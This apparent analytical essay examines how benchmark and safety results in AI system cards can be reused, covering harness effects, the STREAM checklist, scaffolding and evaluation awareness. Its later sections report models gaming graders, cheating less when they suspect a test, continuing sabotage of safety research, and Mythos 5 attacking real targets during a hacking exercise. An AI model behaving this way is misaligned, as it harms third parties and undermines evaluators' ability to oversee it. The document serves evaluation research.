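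The better comparison depends on the question. A company choosing a coding assistant should compare whole systems, because that is what it will use. Someone who wants to know whether the models themselves are improving needs a comparison in which every model has the same tools, or improvements in the tools will look like improvements in the models. The benchmark's own website has a separate leaderboard for this, on which every model gets only a command line. Vals AI, an independent tester, used a similar setup and has since archived the benchmark. Even this setup is not quite neutral, since Vals AI observed that the models that did well tended to be skilled at using the command line.

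OpenAI also has an interest here, because it suggests Codex as a possible shared harness for comparing different companies' models, and that could favour models it trained to use Codex. But its warning about under-testing is sound. GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when the harness condensed earlier work to keep the important parts available. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent, with gains continuing at the larger budget. So a score from a small fixed budget is a lower limit on what the model can do.

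### Letting outsiders run the tests

The critic of the Opus 4.6 table has proposed that developers stop running the benchmarks they publish at a release. Developers would instead give independent testers access to the model at least a week before release, and the testers would commit to publishing the results on release day. If a company wanted its own tools used, the testers would run the model with those tools and with a standard setup, and report both scores. The testers would ideally be non-profits that specialise in fields such as coding or biosecurity. Companies, governments and donors would fund them, but they would not depend on any single funder, and no company would sit on their boards.

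The precedent for this is Euro NCAP, which has published independent crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. It sometimes changes its tests, but marks ratings from different periods as not comparable. Car makers take part voluntarily because good ratings sell cars. AI companies have less reason to take part as long as they all benefit from large self-reported numbers, but governments and other big customers could demand an outside test before signing a contract. Testers would also have to confirm that the model they received is nearly the same as the one the public gets, which is hard.

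Outside testing would not guarantee that scores agree. On a test of financial analysis, Vals AI got 55.2 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, while Anthropic got 61.07 per cent with what it described as the same settings. Anthropic published both scores but did not explain the gap, which readers could not have detected from either score alone.

A common setup also wouldn't fix faulty tests or leaked answers, so outside testers would need to write new tasks and keep some of them private. Published scores would not change unless someone reran the older models. The proposal's first step is for companies to agree on shared methods for public benchmarks and publish a joint report with new scores for current and retired models. That would give analysts a consistent series to replace the old one, if the companies still have the retired models and are willing to pay for the runs.

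## Safety test results in system cards

Developers publish coding scores mainly to show how good a model is, but they publish the safety results in the same system card to justify the decision to release it. In the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon (a level it calls CB-1). It also judges that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon (CB-2). Anthropic therefore released Fable 5.1, the version for general use, with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor.

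A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know which side of a threshold the model falls on. It doesn't need a number that outsiders can compare with a rival's, and the test conditions that suit its decision may not help outsiders answer their own questions. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports how the model behaves as an agent without the extra safeguards that apply in production. This is a sensible way to examine the model itself, but the results don't show how often a customer could get harmful help from the finished product.

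### Three reports against a checklist

STREAM, a 2025 reporting standard, sets out what readers need to know about a chemical or biological benchmark to interpret a developer's result. Its first version has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | What the developer should report |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The danger the test relates to, the results that would rule it in or out, and a sample item with an answer |
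| Construction and grading | The number and type of items, and who or what graded the answers |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards in force, and the prompts, tools and other methods |
| Performance | Typical or best scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | How human experts did on the same test, or another point of comparison |
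| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, the evidence for it, and what would have changed it |

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied this standard, which they had all helped to write, to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These reports were all from spring 2025 and among the most detailed at the time. For most tests, two of the researchers scored the report separately, and then all three settled any disagreements. Before finalising their assessments, they sent them to the companies' safety teams and considered the objections.

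Some of the criteria are alternatives to each other, so the comparison counts 23. At least one report met 16 of these fully or partly, but no account of a single test came close. OpenAI's account of a test on laboratory protocols met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, and its account of another test met 8 of 22. Anthropic's best account met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's best met 5 of 19.

No report met the other seven criteria. In particular, none gave a sample question, fully described the elicitation, or stated which results would have changed the company's conclusion. Companies may withhold sample questions because they could reveal dangerous information or leak into training data, and elicitation methods because they could help an attacker or a competitor. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one question with sensitive parts, such as the name of a pathogen, removed, and showing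 the elicitation details to an independent expert who can vouch for them publicly.

Missing details can change what a reader concludes. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to find problems in laboratory procedures. Someone using the report to track biological risk would have recorded no progress. But OpenAI had used a version of the test in which the model picks one correct option. After OpenAI's report came out, SecureBio, which makes the test, recommended a harder version in which the model has to pick every correct option. On that version, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. OpenAI could not have followed this recommendation, but it could have warned readers that the easier version might no longer distinguish between the models.

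Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications to the company's chart. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest, which makes its results look much more worrying. However, scores taken from other publications may not be comparable. On the virology test, the experts took a harder version than the model did, so the comparison overstates how well the model did relative to them.

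Anthropic's report included results from 33 private questions on bioweapons. Without an example, a reader can't tell whether the questions require facts that any student could look up or a detailed plan. With so few questions, a score near 50 per cent has a standard error of almost 9 percentage points.

The comparison covers only three reports from one season, and reasonable people could score some of the criteria differently. It also measures disclosure, not safety, so a company could score well by describing a dangerous model thoroughly.

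### When the results don't settle the claim

Even with full disclosure, a test result may not support the developer's conclusion. A 2025 critique of reports from the same three companies argued that most of the results did not support the companies' conclusions. According to the critique, the companies rarely explained why results that often looked strong meant that a model was safe.

One of its examples is OpenAI's biological testing of o3. OpenAI classed a model as high risk if it could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. It considered o3 close to that threshold but not over it, and published four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on three of them, and did so well on the fourth that OpenAI thought the test was reaching its limit.

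OpenAI's conclusion from these results depends on a further premise, that a model can equal experts on such tests and still be of little help to a novice. This may well be true, since a novice can fail in the laboratory for reasons that no written question covers. But according to the critique, OpenAI neither defended the premise nor said what results would have changed its conclusion. Without the premise, the four results fit the claim that o3 had crossed the threshold at least as well as the claim that it had not. Outsiders can therefore reuse the report as evidence that o3 answered these questions at an expert's level, but not that it was below the threshold.

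How reassuring a low score is depends on how well the testers elicited the model's capabilities. On some of the RE-Bench machine-learning tasks, Anthropic scored one version of Claude Sonnet at 0.21 and its successor at 0.24, but METR had already scored the older version at 0.51. The gap between the two testers was ten times the gap between the two models. When Google DeepMind recalculated one of its own results to allow for several attempts, the score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72. The critique picked these cases because they were striking, and conceded that public information doesn't allow a systematic check. Still, OpenAI's o3 report, which Reed and colleagues quote, described evaluations as a lower bound on a model's potential capabilities, so a low score may show only that the tester didn't find the right setup.

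Anthropic's reasoning is easier to follow in its 2026 cards. It defines CB-1 and CB-2 in words, and Anthropic explains that Opus 5.5 did not improve on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. What remains unclear is how much improvement would be enough. In November 2026 Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quoted the Mythos 5.2 card's account of an exercise in which teams worked with the model on two scenarios, one involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one involving rare earths:

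- Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5.
- Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have done the task in 16 hours without the model.
- No report so far had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- The model still exaggerated how new some minor variations on existing work were.

Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz, who regularly reviews system cards, agrees with the decision but asks what higher number would have reversed it. The three reports from 2025 also left out this number. Without it, an outsider can describe Anthropic's judgement but can't apply the same rule to another company's model.

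The Mythos 5.2 card also includes findings from an outside tester, METR (2026), which assessed how well the model could do AI research and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR discloses that it worked unpaid and that Anthropic could review and edit its text. Its observations date from 23 September and concern an early snapshot of the model. By the time the card appeared, on 9 November, METR had published a fuller assessment based on much more internal information. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated there that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. Anthropic had cited the lack of a sustained twofold acceleration in explaining its assessment in the Opus 5.5 card. Someone who relied on the METR summary in the Mythos 5.2 card would miss the evidence most relevant to whether such an acceleration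 was occurring.

### The same models in other setups

Developers often run safety benchmarks by sending questions straight to the model, whereas customers may use the model inside a scaffold. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether safety results still hold when the model runs inside a scaffold. The main experiment collected 62,808 observations from six leading models in four setups. Gringras registered the plan in advance and hid from the assessors which setup had produced each answer.

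| Setup | What happens to the question | Change in measured safety |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The model answers it as written | (baseline) |
| ReAct | The model writes out its reasoning between steps | −0.7 points |
| Multi-agent | Other agents criticise the answer | −0.6 points, not statistically significant |
| Map-reduce | The scaffold splits the task, hands out the parts and merges the results | −7.3 points |

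A loss of 7.3 points means about one extra unsafe answer in every 14 questions (1 / 0.073). Much of the loss occurred because the benchmarks were mostly multiple choice and the map-reduce scaffold dropped the answer options when it split up the task. Passing the options on to each part recovered between 40 and 89 per cent of the loss. The remaining 0.8 to 4.4 points may reflect a real change in how safely the models behave.

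Gringras then compared answer formats on five models. Safety scores on the same items differed by 5 to 20 points depending on whether the model chose from a list or answered in its own words. On a bias benchmark, a model could score 83 per cent with answer options and 99 per cent without them. No scaffold made as large a difference as the format did, and changing the scaffold while keeping the same format typically moved scores by less than 2 points.

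This suggests that an average score carries over fairly well to a different scaffold, provided that the questions reach the model intact. It also suggests that a multiple-choice score is a poor estimate of the share of safe answers customers will get, because customers seldom give the model a list of options.

The effect also varies widely between models, which the averages don't show. In a separate experiment on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the map-reduce scaffold lowered a Claude Opus model's safety score by 16.8 points and raised a Llama model's by 18.8. So no general correction could convert scores from one setup to the other.

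Gringras also estimated how consistently the benchmarks ranked the models, on a scale where 0 means that a combined safety score would have no reliability. The estimate was 0, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0 to 0.75. Four benchmarks are too few to establish whether such a score would be reliable. The result doesn't prove that an overall safety ranking is meaningless, but it is no reason to trust one. It is also consistent with the weak agreement between safety benchmarks that Desai and colleagues found.

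One weakness of the study, which Gringras discloses, is that its software was built mostly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models tested. The study covers everyday problems such as bias, sycophancy and needless refusals. Whether tests for weapons or sabotage are equally sensitive to format is an open question.

### When a model suspects a test

A model may also behave differently in a test because of evaluation awareness, which is its recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026), a safety lab, warns that a model capable of both deception and evaluation awareness could appear harmless in tests and act differently once deployed.

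The figures can mislead even if the model has no such plan. Suppose it misbehaves in 1 per cent of the runs in which it suspects a test and in 10 per cent of the others. If s is the share of runs in which it suspects a test, the measured rate of misbehaviour, in per cent, is

1 × s + 10 × (1 − s)

If a model suspects a test in 40 per cent of runs (s = 0.4), its measured rate of misbehaviour is 6.4 per cent. If a later model behaves the same way but suspects a test in 90 per cent of runs, its measured rate is 1.9 per cent. The later model looks more than three times as safe, although both would misbehave 10 per cent of the time for customers whose requests don't resemble a test.

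Models now commonly suspect that they are being tested. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced this suspicion significantly more often than earlier models. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. The institute tracks this as part of a wider study of oversight, which often relies on a second AI that reads an agent's actions and reasoning. In the technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make such oversight possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

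Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2, 43 per cent, is the share of audit transcripts in which awareness of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice, as measured with tools that read the model's internal activity. The 96 per cent figure uses a different definition, so putting both on one chart would mix two measures. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's measure gave 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 for Mythos 5.1 and 32 for Opus 5. Its main objection is that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. In terms of the example, Anthropic has published something like s but not the two rates of misbehaviour, so readers can't work out how far to adjust the results.

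In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) measured the effect by running the same test with and without a clue, in an environment designed to tempt models into cheating. Fable 5.2 took the forbidden shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line made little difference for Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it.

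In a larger set of such traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 per cent of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30 per cent. But Fable 5.2 did exploit a flawed grader on an ordinary coding task, and peralice had the impression that the two models exploit weak graders about equally often. Anyone who reused only the trap results would probably overrate Fable 5.2's honesty. Peralice calls the findings very tentative because the work took a couple of days and the test with the added line covered a single environment.

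Evaluation awareness weakens bad results less than good ones. The UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

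Newer models behaved better, but the institute and Anthropic disagree about why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives the two explanations as improved training and the models' awareness that they were being evaluated. Since the people who ran and studied the tests can't agree, a reader who has only the published rates is unlikely to settle the question.

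The institute's sabotage tests raise the same difficulty. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, in which a model works as a research assistant in a simulated AI laboratory and has chances to undermine safety research. In a later round, testers placed models partway through an act of sabotage. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it 7 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for Sonnet 4.6, 3 per cent for Opus 4.6 and zero for Opus 4.7. UK AISI advises caution with these results because models are increasingly aware of being evaluated and because the tests cover only some kinds of misbehaviour. Opus 4.7 may be less inclined to sabotage, or it may be better at recognising the test.

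Apollo Research argues that outside testers need access to a model's internals to deal with this. They could then repeat the test while altering the model's internal activity, a technique called steering, as evaluators did with Mythos Preview. Someone reusing the results with only the system card can't do anything similar.

### What a card can be evidence of

Reed and colleagues also reused system cards, and their reuse holds up well because they asked what developers had reported. System cards are direct evidence of that. Even if the test results are wrong, the cards can show which dangers a company tested for, which thresholds it set, what it claimed about a model and how its reporting changed from year to year.

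Anyone reusing results from a system card should record which version they used, because a card can change after release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out on 9 June, and two days later the company corrected the model's name on several figures and the effort setting given for one test. A missing result also does not show that nobody ran the test. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) used the published reports on several open models to fill in a standard form for each, and the safety section for Qwen3-4B-Base was empty. Somebody may still have tested that model and published the results elsewhere or not at all.

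System cards rarely support a ranking of developers by safety, because each company chooses its own tests, versions and thresholds, and companies' models may differ in how often they recognise that they are being tested. A company can also rank lower for being candid. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. A company that had searched less thoroughly for such incidents might still rate its risk as very low, and would then rank higher.

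In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose that every evaluation come with a structured account of its context. They scored 20 reports on leading models, published between 2023 and 2025, on how fully each covered six topics, with scores ranging from 0 for no reporting to 2 for comprehensive reporting.

| Topic | Average score |
|---|---|
| What the evaluators tested | 1.25 |
| How they tested it | 1.15 |
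| Who reviewed the work, and how readers can raise problems | 1.10 |
| Who the evaluators were | 0.75 |
| What access, time and money they had | 0.35 |
| How the evaluators were chosen and who paid them | 0.15 |

The two lowest scores concern facts that readers can hardly guess, such as whether the evaluators could switch off a model's safeguards or depended on the developer for their income. METR's note in the Mythos 5.2 card discloses that its agreement was unpaid and that Anthropic had a chance to make edits, which is the kind of disclosure Staufer and colleagues want. Like STREAM, their scores measure how thoroughly an evaluation is reported, not how well it was carried out. Two companies' results would be comparable only if both had run similar tests under similar conditions, but complete audit cards would at least let a reader see whether they had.
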